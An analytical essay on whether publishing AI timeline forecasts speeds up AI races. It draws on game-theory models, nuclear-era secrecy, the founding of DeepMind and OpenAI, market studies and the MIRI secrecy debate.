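*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that keep advancing a dangerous technology until they decide to stop for good. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both will advance the technology only up to a limit. If they find out too slowly, a firm that stops loses ground for a long time before its rival notices and stops too, so both may race forever, which makes disaster certain.

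Faster news doesn't always help, though. Two firms that each fear the other may never stop could still agree to stop on a fixed date, but each would be tempted to keep racing until it had proof that the other had stopped. When news is slow, waiting for proof carries a high risk of disaster, so they may stick to the date. Somewhat faster news can lower that risk enough that they would rather wait, which ruins the agreement. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, each firm sees only about an 8% chance that the other is willing to stop. Stopping can work if the news takes more than about 2.3 times, or less than about 0.56 times, the average wait for a disaster while the race continues. Anywhere in between, both firms race until disaster.

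The same economists studied hidden AI models after Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called in September 2026 for companies to slow down so that safety research could catch up. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), safety research advances at a fixed fraction *g* of the top speed of AI development, and disaster becomes possible only when AI gets ahead of safety research. Two companies can agree to keep pace with safety research, but neither can see the other's models until they are released, a period *L* after they are built. A company that secretly returns to full speed can therefore gain a lead of *L*(1 − *g*) before anyone notices. If *g* is one half and the delay is six months, the lead equals three months of full-speed work.

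If the risk is low, the companies race no matter how quickly they learn about each other's progress. If it is high enough, they can keep to the agreement despite any delay in learning about it. At risk levels in between, the agreement fails if the delay is too long. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for example by letting an evaluator such as METR work inside them.

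This is a good reason to publish more about what companies are doing, but there is a serious difficulty. In the model, both companies estimate the danger correctly. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that in practice, even developers who are trying to act responsibly will probably disagree about what is safe. One company might then see its rival's progress clearly and still not know whether the rival had broken the agreement or only judged the risk differently.

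There is a little experimental evidence on how people behave in an AI race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired 338 participants, who repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a participant one step forward. An unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and gave a larger immediate payoff, but raised their own risk of a setback if they won or tied. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

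The researchers had predicted that people would be more careful when the maximum risk was higher, and that their general attitude to risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. Further exploration of the results found that people were more likely to make an unsafe choice just after their opponent had made one. People who were behind also took more risks than people who were ahead, which is the behaviour that worries those who want to hide who is leading. But this effect was statistically significant in only one of two versions of the analysis, and it was slightly reversed in the estimate for people who had just made an unsafe choice themselves. The opponent's last move predicted choices more reliably than the state of the race did. Since the experiment never hid the opponent's moves, it can't show whether secrecy would have made people more careful.

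### What a timeline forecast reveals

In all these models, the information is about a particular competitor, while most timeline analyses describe the whole field. The surveys, prediction markets and computing-power models that Sarma and colleagues reviewed estimate when somebody will build AGI. A company that reads a forecast of 2032 learns nothing directly about Δ, because the forecast is the same whether the company is first or fifth.

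Some published forecasts describe who is ahead. *AI 2027* follows a fictional American company with a Chinese rival behind it, and Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024) treats AGI as a contest between the American and Chinese governments. These are outsiders' estimates, though, and the leading developers presumably have better ones. METR's measurements of the tasks that AI agents can finish also let readers compare companies, because METR tests named models. But rivals learn little from these measurements that they couldn't find out by testing the released models themselves.

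Evidence about a company's unreleased models, such as METR's finding on how fast Anthropic was improving its systems, helps competitors judge where that company stands and how quickly it is moving. Sarma and colleagues want companies to track how far AI has automated their own research, which they consider the most relevant early sign of a sudden jump in capabilities. They expect companies to be reluctant to share these figures, partly for competitive reasons, and think outsiders' estimates from indirect signals will be much less accurate.

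A forecast for the whole field could still help a company work out its position, even if the forecast doesn't name a leader. Suppose there is a convincing argument in the forecast that computing power will decide when transformative AI arrives. A company that knew its own computing power, but not how much this mattered, would then have a better idea of its capability. If Epoch AI or somebody else has published estimates of its competitors' computing power, the company could also estimate how far ahead or behind it is.

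Forecasts can also affect a race by changing what people believe about the technology. Emery-Xu and colleagues think that states which expect rapid, predictable progress tend to see the race as more decisive, and so are more willing to give up safety. They warn that hype about rapid progress can raise the risk unnecessarily if it isn't well founded. A confident prediction that AGI will arrive next year might raise the risk in this way even if it contained no information about any company.

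*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion using a model of two states that can either race towards superintelligence or pause. In the model, certainty that superintelligence is achievable encourages the states to race. Moderate uncertainty makes pausing rational in more situations, because neither state can be sure that it would win a race.

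However, the most important quantity in their model is how bad each state thinks losing control of a superintelligence would be. If both think it would be bad enough relative to the benefit of winning, each will pause out of self-interest. A published analysis might therefore push governments in both directions, since its forecast date could encourage them to race and its argument about loss of control could encourage them to stop. But the model is only weak evidence for this, because Roussel and colleagues assumed how uncertainty affects each side's chance of winning and did not test how governments react to forecasts.

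### When secrecy frightens rivals

The opposing argument is that secrecy causes races. In a forum discussion about whether to keep AI timelines private, one participant argued that people become frightened when they don't know what others will do, and that countries often spy on each other partly to avoid needless arms races. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* adds that what one side sees as reasonable hedging can look like aggression to the other. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* says that racing also tends to increase secrecy, so secrecy and racing could reinforce each other.

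In the race for the atomic bomb, for example, the United States didn't know how far Germany had got, and Emery-Xu and colleagues think this partly explains why it put speed ahead of safety. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing to help develop the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail.

Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that the missile race of the 1950s might not have happened if the Soviet Union had credibly revealed how few missiles it had. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. When the Americans discovered their mistake in 1961, they had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. But Emery-Xu and colleagues also report that the United States had more than 1,000 by 1965, so it built nearly all of them after learning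 that it was ahead. Some may already have been on order, but fear of a hidden Soviet lead can hardly explain the whole build-up.

Other cases favour secrecy. The Soviet Union publicly launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in October 1957. The Americans, who were close behind, launched their own four months later, and the space race followed. South Africa secretly assembled a nuclear weapon in 1979 and five more by 1990 without prompting its rivals to build any. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate their model, so the cases show that the effects are possible but not how often each occurs.

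Another participant in the forum discussion described how secrecy can cause trouble even when there is nothing to hide. The United States justified the Space Shuttle as a way to save money, but the figures didn't support this. Soviet officials assumed that their rivals were acting rationally and must have a secret use for it, so they built a copy to be ready when they found out what that use was. An AI company that suddenly closed its research or bought far more computing power without explaining why might provoke a similar reaction.

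A forecast of when the field will reach AGI would do little to calm such a rival, which wants to know what this particular company has built and plans to do next. The company could tell the rival this itself, but Khrushchev's false claims about Soviet missiles show why a sensible rival would want someone independent to check.

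## Have past forecasts and warnings drawn people into building AI?

People who think that warnings speed up a dangerous technology usually cite the same few cases. Physicists who feared an atomic bomb in 1939 helped start the American effort to build one. The founders of DeepMind and OpenAI had read about the dangers of AI before they set up their companies. In 2024 a widely read essay predicted AGI by about 2027, and five months later a US commission called for a "Manhattan Project" to build it. A case like this is evidence of acceleration only if someone read the warning, acted because of it, and made something happen sooner than it otherwise would have.

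### Szilard and the uranium secret

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard began to worry about nuclear weapons in 1933, five years before anyone split a uranium atom. He realised that if one particle could make an atom release two, a chain reaction might follow. In 1935 he tried to warn his British colleagues, according to *Scientists with a secret*, Weart's 1976 history of the episode. He proposed that physicists share dangerous results only with laboratories in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries. The leading British physicists found secrecy alien to science. They also thought his chain reaction was unworkable, and they were right about the versions he was then considering. Szilard did persuade the British government to keep his patent on the idea secret. It stayed unpublished until 1949, according to The Nuclear Secrecy Blog.

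After two German chemists split uranium in December 1938, Szilard tried again from New York. He asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep work on fission secret, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" Fermi thought caution meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it meant assuming one would happen.

In February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a team in Paris, that he might later send a cable about stopping publication. No cable had come by March, when the French team published its discovery that splitting uranium releases neutrons, the particles that would keep a chain reaction going. The Columbia group had just found the same thing and agreed to hold its papers back. Szilard's friends then cabled Paris to ask the French to do the same, and two prominent British physicists promised their support.

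Joliot refused because he disliked secrecy in principle and doubted that every laboratory would keep to such an unusual agreement. If others published first, his team might struggle to raise money for its work on nuclear power. A mistaken news release had also led the French to think that the important facts were already public in America.

On 22 April *Nature* published the French team's estimate that each fission released between three and four neutrons. The paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. George Thomson decided to warn the British government, and three German scientists wrote to theirs. Weart thinks the news may also have prompted Soviet physicists to write to their Academy of Sciences. Official research programmes followed in Britain, Germany and perhaps the Soviet Union.

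The estimate was too high. The true figure is about 2.5, and the Columbia group's estimate of about two made a chain reaction look barely possible. The overestimate may have led governments to start work sooner than an accurate figure would have.

Still, the French paper probably brought the official programmes forward by months rather than years, because many others were close to the same conclusions. Physicists in five countries had rushed to repeat the German experiment, according to the Nuclear Museum. An American news service had also run a headline in February about a possible explosive chain reaction. Over the next year, groups in the United States, France, Germany and the Soviet Union each worked out, without publishing, that a reactor could run if they found a suitable material to slow the neutrons down.

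Albert Einstein's letter to President Roosevelt, which Szilard helped write in the summer of 1939, is much more famous but seems to have achieved less. In it, Einstein forecast that a chain reaction was almost certainly achievable in the immediate future and warned that this could lead to extremely powerful bombs. Roosevelt responded by setting up a committee, which Weart describes as all but inactive. When Szilard raised the problem of secrecy with it in April 1940, the only response was a suggestion that the scientists censor themselves.

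A private analysis can speed up a technology a great deal if it reaches people who can fund the work. In early 1940, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, calculated that an atomic bomb would need only a small amount of the rare form of uranium. They gave the calculation to the British government but never published it. It led to a British report in 1941 that concluded a bomb was feasible, and the American programme became large only after that report. The calculation arguably did more to bring the bomb forward than any public warning.

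Secrecy about technical results worked at least once. In 1940 Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the number. Fermi lost his temper, but a senior colleague, George Pegram, eventually sided with Szilard, and the number stayed secret. Later that year German scientists measured the same quantity wrongly, gave up on carbon and turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen they never got enough of. Weart thinks that publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. The secrecy also had a drawback, because the British too came to regard carbon as an unlikely choice.

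People who want AI forecasters to be discreet can therefore find support in Szilard's story, but he wanted to slow down only Germany, and he wanted America to go faster. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the US government's own account of the project, credits the same small group around him with the early efforts both to restrict publication and to get government money. Someone who thinks that any country's superintelligence could kill everyone would have no reason to urge their own government to speed up, as the letter to Roosevelt did.

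### The founders of DeepMind and OpenAI

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist, has warned for more than two decades that powerful AI could, and probably will, kill everyone. In February 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tweeted that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". According to the tweet, reproduced in the newsletter Smoking Robot, Yudkowsky got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind raise money when hardly anyone took AGI seriously, and was critical to the decision to start OpenAI. Yudkowsky is one of Altman's harshest critics, so the "more than anyone else" may be partly a joke at Yudkowsky's expense. Altman's specific claims are more useful because there is other evidence about them.

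Ray Kurzweil's optimistic forecast helped to create DeepMind, a clear case of a timeline forecast drawing someone into building AI. Shane Legg told TIME that he was working as a software engineer when he read Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He then predicted a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028, and took this seriously enough to go back to university, where he began a doctorate in 2003. In 2010 he founded DeepMind with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. The forecast also led to safety work, since Legg went on to run DeepMind's technical team on AGI safety.

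Yudkowsky seems to have helped DeepMind raise money more through his contacts than through anything he published. His institute ran a conference, the Singularity Summit, where Hassabis and Legg got the chance to pitch to Peter Thiel, who became their most important early investor. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who became worried about AI after reading Yudkowsky, also invested, though he has said that his fund joined only in later rounds and ended up with about 1% of the company. If Thiel had turned the founders down in 2010, they might have been delayed, but perhaps by two or three years at most, because by 2013 neural networks had begun to win image-recognition contests and big technology companies were competing for the people who could build them.

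Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which explains how a superintelligent system could escape control, came out in 2014. That was too late to have influenced the founding of DeepMind, but the book could have influenced the founding of OpenAI. Elon Musk recommended it to his Twitter followers that summer, and Altman praised it on his blog in February 2015. Three months later, Altman emailed Musk the proposal that became OpenAI.

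The email is in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection of messages made public through the lawsuit between Musk and Altman and OpenAI's replies to it. Altman wrote that he had been wondering whether it was possible to "stop humanity from developing AI", and thought it almost definitely wasn't. If AI was going to be developed anyway, he thought it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through some kind of nonprofit.

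Fear of AI clearly mattered to this argument, and Bostrom's book may well have strengthened that fear. But the fear would have been an equally good reason to lobby for regulation, which Altman also meant to do. It became a reason to build AI because of the belief that Google would build it regardless. Bostrom had warned about this kind of competition in the race model he wrote with Armstrong and Shulman two years before OpenAI's founders started talking.

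Musk's own explanation also centres on Google. He testified in April 2026 that he had asked Google's co-founder Larry Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page said this would be fine as long as AI survived. Musk said he objected, and that "the reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'speciesist,'" according to Emirates 24|7's *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*. He was suing OpenAI for betraying its nonprofit mission, so he had an interest in making its origins sound principled. The jury didn't have to decide whether his account of those origins was true, because it found that he had sued too late, KTVU's *Live updates* reported.

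Emails from the time are better evidence, and they show the same preoccupation. In November 2015 Musk insisted on announcing a $1 billion funding commitment, arguing that $100 million would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending. In February 2016 he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that OpenAI should do whatever it took to hire the best people.

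Musk thought DeepMind's chance of creating a "deep mind" would probably pass 10% within two or three years, though it might not pass 50%, and he used this estimate to argue for more urgency. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, replied that the field still lacked key ideas. Musk's forecast was never published, and his timeline was much shorter than those in most public forecasts of the day, so withholding public forecasts would not have removed this source of pressure.

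It is unclear how much later AI would have come without OpenAI. To some extent the company only moved talent around, since one of its recruiting emails lists candidates who already worked at Google and Facebook, including one on $800,000 a year. But if Gwern was right that its competitors didn't believe in scaling, OpenAI made a bet that nobody else was ready to make, and large language models might have taken considerably longer without it. This is the strongest argument that warnings accelerated AI.

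In the Astral Codex Ten post *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, the blogger Scott Alexander holds OpenAI responsible for speeding up AI a good deal. He recalls that people working on alignment in the early 2010s wanted above all to avoid a race, and hoped that DeepMind, then the only big AI company, could go slowly and get everything right. He says Musk "murdered that plan" by founding OpenAI. He adds that the Metaculus forecast for superintelligence moved from 2043 to 2031 in about a year, which would leave alignment researchers eight years instead of twenty.

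OpenAI can't be blamed for all twelve of those lost years, though. When a company does something impressive, forecasters learn that AI is easier to build than they had thought, so they would have moved their dates earlier even if the company had not sped up AI at all. Alexander also suspected that Metaculus had overreacted.

One participant in a forum discussion of Yudkowsky's influence viewed this history more favourably. They argued that AGI would otherwise have come from finance or from technology giants that gave no thought to safety, and that having DeepMind and OpenAI in the lead was a clear improvement. If so, the warnings affected who built AI more than when it was built. This argument was easier to make before OpenAI and Google began competing as hard as they do now.

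### *Situational Awareness*

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's team for controlling superintelligence until the company dismissed him in the spring of 2024. That June he published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays about 165 pages long. His forecast mostly extrapolated from growth in spending on computing and improvements in algorithms. He estimated that each was adding about half an order of magnitude a year to the effective computing power behind the best models, for a combined increase of about tenfold a year. A few more years at that rate would bring another jump as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which he said made AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". He argued that AI systems could then take over AI research and reach superintelligence within about a year.

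In the essays, Aschenbrenner also expected the US government to take charge of AGI development by 2027 or 2028. He wanted the labs to protect their technical secrets from China much better, and argued that the United States and its allies had to stay ahead. Like Szilard, he wanted to keep methods secret while alarming a government enough to make it act.

Critics in the AI risk community mostly objected to the second half of Aschenbrenner's essays. Many had similar timelines but thought the essays fed an arms race by treating one as inevitable. A Chinese official could read them as a statement of American intentions. One reply is that the contest had already started, since the United States had restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, twenty months before he published.

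In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, urged it as its leading recommendation to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" for racing to AGI. The commission's proposals included long-term government contracts for AI, cloud and data centre companies. Its language is close enough to Aschenbrenner's to make people suspect a connection, and commissioners could easily have read his essays, which had circulated widely in Washington and Silicon Valley.

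The evidence for this is circumstantial, however. Almost everyone uses the Manhattan Project as a comparison, and Altman was doing so in private nine years earlier. The commission's job is to assess competition with China, so it would have worried about that without a former OpenAI employee's prompting. Its plan was also less cautious than the one in *Situational Awareness*, which gave a lot of space to security and the problem of controlling superintelligence. The most one can reasonably say is that *Situational Awareness* made it easier for such a body to cite a short timeline, or at least to take one for granted.

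The link to investment is much more direct, because Aschenbrenner started an investment firm at about the same time. Its first backers included Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, and the technology investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross. By the summer of 2025 the fund reportedly had more than $1.5 billion. So at least some investors will invest large sums on the basis of a short timeline, which counts against Ben West's impression that hardly anyone believes in one without being scared by it.

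Most of this money probably did little to speed up AI, since the fund has largely bought publicly traded shares from other investors. But suppose that it had all gone into new computing power, and that the same sum did so every year. Against capital spending of nearly $1 trillion a year, $1.5 billion is a rise of 0.15%. With computing power growing fivefold each year, that would bring AI forward by

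ln(1.0015) / ln(5) = 0.00093 years, or about eight hours.

If the essays did accelerate AI by more than that, they probably did it through governments.

### Bond yields after new models

Cases like these involve a few people. Financial markets are a more systematic test because prices reflect how thousands of investors react to each piece of news about AI.

In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) looked at US government bonds around 30 dates between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and December 2025. On each date, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. They preferred bonds to technology shares because a share can rise when investors merely expect one company to make money, whereas the yield on a long-term government bond (the annual return at its current price) depends on what investors expect for the whole economy. People have less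 reason to save now if they expect to be either much richer or dead in 20 years. Lenders would then want a higher return, so in the standard theory both hopes and fears about transformative AI push yields up.

In fact, yields fell by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and the drop lasted about six weeks. To test whether this was chance, Andrews and Farboodi drew 5,000 sets of random dates, with the same number in each year as the real releases, and checked how often a change as large occurred around them. Over 15 trading days on either side of a release, the result was statistically significant even after they corrected for testing many bonds (p = 0.039, where 0.05 is the usual threshold). Over 30 days on either side, it was not (p = 0.13). A second test, which required fewer assumptions about the timing of releases, gave weaker results for the two windows (p =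 0.08 and p = 0.15).

They then sorted the releases by how Metaculus's median date for AGI moved around each one. It moved earlier for 17 releases and later for the other 13. Yields fell mainly around the releases in the first group, so investors seem to be reacting to how fast AI is advancing and not only to the publicity around a launch.

It isn't clear what investors are thinking. Taken at face value, the simplest economic model implies that the average release made them expect annual consumption growth to be 0.049 percentage points lower, or made them think an extreme outcome, such as human extinction or unlimited abundance, was 0.098 percentage points less likely each year. Either would be a strange response to evidence of faster progress.

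Other economists have suggested explanations that don't require investors to become gloomier about growth. Rich households may receive most of the gains from AI and save them, which would raise demand for safe bonds. Howard Kung and James Paron, who worked on The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, favour the idea that good news about AI improves the government's expected finances and so makes its debt safer. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, found that yields rise rather than fall after releases of open models, which anyone can download and run.

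The main limitation of these studies for the argument about publishing forecasts is that they all examine the release of new models. When the Metaculus forecast changes after a release, the release has caused the changes in both the forecast and bond yields. Andrews and Farboodi expect forecasters on the site to react more slowly than investors do. If they are right, an investor who waited for the forecast to change would be late. The effect on AI developers would also be tiny, since a fall of 0.1 percentage points in interest rates saves a company that borrows $10 billion for data centres about $10 million a year.

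There seems to be no comparable study of forecasts, and it would be difficult to do one well because influential forecasts are rare and their effects are hard to separate from those of other news. *AI 2027* came out on 3 April 2025, the day after President Trump announced tariffs that caused share prices to fall sharply around the world. Nvidia's shares had been rising rapidly for more than a year when its market value first passed $3 trillion, in the same week that Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, so the timing is weak evidence of his influence.

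### Warnings that nobody acted on

The famous cases are all famous because something came of them. Estimating how often warnings accelerate a technology would also require counting the warnings people ignored, and the same stories include several. Szilard gave much the same warning in 1935 as in 1939, but no government started a bomb programme because of the earlier warning. Musk testified that he tried to warn President Obama about AI, which "was not good enough to seem scary smart" at the time, as quoted in ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026). Andy Jones's post about an AI overhang apparently persuaded no executive to spend a billion dollars.

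The warnings that led people to build reached readers who had money or technical skill, believed a rival was about to build the technology first, and could see that it was beginning to work. In late 2026, AI companies meet all these conditions even without forecasts. Governments have money and rivals, but most are less sure how close the technology is, so a convincing forecast could still influence them.

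We also can't know how AI would have developed if nobody had issued warnings, but many of the people who made modern AI possible weren't responding to forecasts. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for their work on neural networks, thought Legg's prediction was crazy until 2023, according to TIME. They believed human-level AI was a long way off when they built the methods that DeepMind and OpenAI relied on.

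The warnings also produced most of the early work on making AI safe. TIME describes Yudkowsky as one of the founders of the alignment field. That benefit may outweigh the time they cost. Suppose that the warnings left the world *T* years to prepare instead of *T* + *a*, but raised the amount of risk that safety research removes each year from *r*₀ to *r*₁. They reduced the overall risk if

*r*₁ × *T* > *r*₀ × (*T* + *a*), which means *r*₁/*r*₀ > 1 + *a*/*T*.

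Suppose two decades of warnings shortened the time available for safety research from 25 years to 20. The warnings were still worthwhile if they made that research at least 25% more productive per year. They very probably did, given how few people worked on safety before. But others might have founded the field a few years later, and work done long before modern language models may have reduced risk by less per year than this simple formula assumes.

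By the same calculation, a new forecast could make up for the lost time with a much smaller benefit to safety research, because much less time would be lost. If transformative AI is two years away and a forecast brings it forward by 2.3 days, safety research has to become only about 0.3% more productive. But a new forecast may also help safety research less, because the field already exists and most of the people in it have heard that time is short.

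## Should the reasons for a forecast be public, or only the date?

Szilard wanted American officials to know that an atomic bomb might be possible, but he didn't want German physicists to know how few neutrons carbon absorbs. An AI forecaster could similarly publish a date and keep the technical reasons private. But nobody can check a date without the reasons for it. People on LessWrong argued about this in 2019, after a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) called short AI timelines a scam.

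### MIRI's secrecy policy

In November 2018, MIRI, Yudkowsky's nonprofit, announced that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Soares (2018) explained in *2018 Update* that results would stay inside the institute unless someone decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit to safety.

Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, said its researchers were trying to become less confused about what it means to aim a powerful AI at a goal. He couldn't predict whether this understanding would also help people build AI, and compared it with interval arithmetic and probability theory. Interval arithmetic replaces each number in a calculation with a lower and an upper bound, which shows how large the error could be. It doesn't make computers faster, so sharing it is safe. Probability theory can't recognise a picture of a cat by itself, but it was central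 to how people discovered machine learning. The effects of sharing an idea like that might not appear for five or ten years, when it would be too late to withdraw it.

Soares also thought that secrecy helped researchers think. They had been avoiding ideas that might be dangerous to share, and they reported thinking more freely when everyone in the room knew the discussion would stay private. He expected substantial drawbacks, because MIRI would find it harder to hire people, raise money and get useful criticism.

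The policy covered research results, which a forecast needn't contain. Soares thought secrecy about MIRI's work mattered less if AGI was close, since the ideas would have little time to influence how other people built it. But his colleagues disagreed about timelines, and he didn't want a policy that was safe only if AGI was close.

Some people already had the same worry about forecasts. In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021), Jessica Taylor, who worked at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, recalled being discouraged from writing a blog post that estimated when AI would arrive. The argument was that a real conversation about the subject among rationalists, the community around LessWrong, would make AI come sooner.

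### Taylor's accusation

Taylor's 2019 essay began with an unnamed organisation that claimed AGI was probably less than 20 years away. The organisation said many of its reasons were secret because they would help people build AGI sooner. A colleague told Taylor this was "a really good lie", since nobody could disprove it.

Taylor's main argument was that people have an incentive to promise quick results, because doing so tends to raise more money. In 2009, for example, the founder of the Human Brain Project predicted he would simulate a human brain within ten years. According to Taylor, the project got €1.3 billion from the European Union and failed.

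Fear of a rival can also attract funding. Japan launched its Fifth Generation project in 1982 to build intelligent computers. American companies responded by forming a research consortium, and the US Defense Department began a large programme. The Japanese project fell far short of its goals, and some American computer scientists said privately that their colleagues had exaggerated the threat to get government funding.

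Taylor also thought that AI researchers discouraged doubt. Hubert Dreyfus said that after he criticised the field in 1965, colleagues working on AI didn't dare to be seen having lunch with him. More recently, researchers complained that Gary Marcus pointed out the limits of deep learning without offering a solution. Taylor argued that if critics of one route to AGI must always propose another, every public account of AI will be a story about how AGI might arrive soon.

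She didn't think most people involved were consciously lying, because motivated reasoning could produce the same result. She also allowed that some researchers might have private evidence that AGI was near, though she thought this unlikely.

These incentives are a good reason to ask for evidence, but they don't show that a date is wrong. Someone who had discovered that AGI was close would also attract money by saying so. Taylor mostly left the technical arguments aside, and even a reader who nominated her essay for an award said it wasn't very rigorous and didn't support its hypothesis very well.

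Her scepticism about the dates looks weaker now than when she wrote. She thought it a sign of large-scale deception that 73% of technology executives expected AGI within ten years, or by 2029. In their November 2026 update, Lifland and colleagues all expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. But her objection to secrecy doesn't depend on who was right about the date, because an organisation can predict the right decade for bad reasons, and people can't judge those reasons without seeing them.

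### Technology X and technology Y

The main reply came from a commenter called Vaniver, who worked at MIRI but was writing in a personal capacity. Suppose Vaniver thinks timelines are short because technologies X and Y might fit together neatly. Announcing this reason makes short timelines more likely, because somebody may read it and combine the two. Vaniver compared this to discussing whether nuclear weapons were possible, another technical question on which scientists had private information. Discussing that openly would have had downsides, so secrecy was sensible.

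This comparison supports secrecy about X and Y better than it supports secrecy about the date. In 1939, evidence that a chain reaction was possible was news, and it prompted governments to start research programmes. By 2019, DeepMind and OpenAI had been trying to build AGI for years, so they would have learned little from hearing that someone else thought it possible. X and Y are more like the carbon measurement that Fermi reluctantly kept secret, a specific fact that could save a rival from a serious mistake.

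Publishing the reasons for a forecast might still do very little to speed up AI. A former Conjecture researcher later proposed calling an idea an infohazard only if there is strong evidence that it advances capabilities more than a typical paper at a leading conference and that it works on real systems at scale. Under this proposal, the idea must also not be reasonably well known already and must have no implications for safety.

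Another alignment researcher thought these conditions were too strict. The first rockets would have performed much worse than aeroplanes, and they couldn't work at all until somebody invented the fuel. An important part of a new kind of AI might show no benefit until the other parts existed. But the researcher also thought that somebody had probably already proposed the next breakthrough and attracted little notice. Repeating the idea would matter more if the speaker were a prominent scientist giving a major lecture, or controlled research funding. Unfortunately, people are most likely to follow up hints from the forecasters whose views are most worth hearing.

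Vaniver admitted that a forecaster who keeps quiet may go on believing in a short timeline by mistake. Someone may already have tried to combine X and Y and found that it doesn't work, without the forecaster knowing. Vaniver thought private discussion could reveal many such mistakes, and wasn't convinced that public discussion would do much better.

### Publishing part of the case

Another commenter agreed that naming X and Y had clear downsides, but thought a forecaster could still publish a probability distribution, their outside-view reasons, and the percentage of their case that rested on technical reasons they wouldn't share. Saying which kinds of reasoning had persuaded them would do very little harm. Publishing the outside-view reasons could do a bit more harm, because they might help some capabilities researchers understand the field better.

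The commenter gave four reasons why the lack of good public discussion was a serious problem. Safety researchers were more likely to be wrong, and so to do less relevant work, if outsiders had not scrutinised their reasoning. People across the field were wasting time rederiving the same arguments and working out whom to trust. They also found it harder to build common knowledge and use it to coordinate. Finally, secrecy made the field less credible to outsiders, including other AI researchers.

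A forecaster can publish some of her reasons and withhold the rest. If her four-year estimate rests on a trend and two techniques, for instance, she could publish the estimate and the trend without naming the techniques. Other people could then plan around the date and argue about the trend. But they couldn't tell her if the two techniques don't work together, and several might waste time trying to guess what the techniques are.

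The percentage is also hard to interpret. If she says that 60% of her case is private, she might mean that from the trend alone she would have forecast ten years instead of four, or that she would still have forecast four, but with less confidence. Stating the date that the public reasons support by themselves would be clearer.

Publishing a full probability distribution does prevent one common misunderstanding. When someone spends most of their time preparing for AGI within ten years, other people assume that they expect it by then, though they may think it unlikely. Vaniver pointed out that even a 5% chance of having Lyme disease can justify significant action, because waiting is so harmful, and the same reasoning can apply to AGI. Some of what Taylor saw as distorted forecasting could have been sensible planning of this kind.

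The commenter who proposed partial publication also recalled an older debate about whether to publicise recursive self-improvement, the idea that an AI could repeatedly make itself more capable. Publicity might have pushed researchers to build such systems sooner, but the commenter thought publicising the idea had clearly been the right decision. Warnings about superintelligence probably contributed to the founding of OpenAI, however, which weakens the precedent.

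### When the private argument may be wrong

The same commenter argued that the more likely a private argument is to be wrong, the less harm releasing it does, and Vaniver agreed. If X and Y don't work together, a developer gains nothing from hearing about them.

Suppose a forecaster thinks her argument has a probability *p* of being right. Releasing it would do harm *C* if it is right, and if it is wrong, critics would find the mistake, which is worth *B*. She should release it if

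(1 − *p*) × *B* > *p* × *C*, which means *p* < *B*/(*B* + *C*).

If the harm would be three times as large as the benefit, she should publish only when she is less than 25% confident in the argument.

One problem with this rule is that overconfident people will keep too much secret. They will publish only the arguments they doubt, so critics may never see their worst mistakes. The commenter thought that predictions about AI were usually wrong, and that safety researchers had no compelling advantage over other thoughtful machine learning researchers in predicting how AI would reach human level. If so, forecasters should generally use a lower value of *p* than feels right to them, and publish more.

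The rule also treats the argument as entirely right or entirely wrong. X and Y might halve the cost of training a model even if the forecaster is wrong by 20 years about AGI. Publishing the argument would then help developers while misleading everyone else about the date. A wrong date can also attract investors, just as a correct one can. The likelihood of error is therefore a better reason to publish a doubtful technical idea than to publish a doubtful date.

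### Telling a secret from a bluff

One participant in the 2019 discussion imagined a researcher called Alice who correctly believes that a topic is dangerous to discuss. She can't explain why without revealing the dangerous information, so outsiders who don't trust her may decide that she is lying, or fooling herself, to gain status. The participant thought this was unfair to Alice, and that pressure to explain herself might also affect what research she did.

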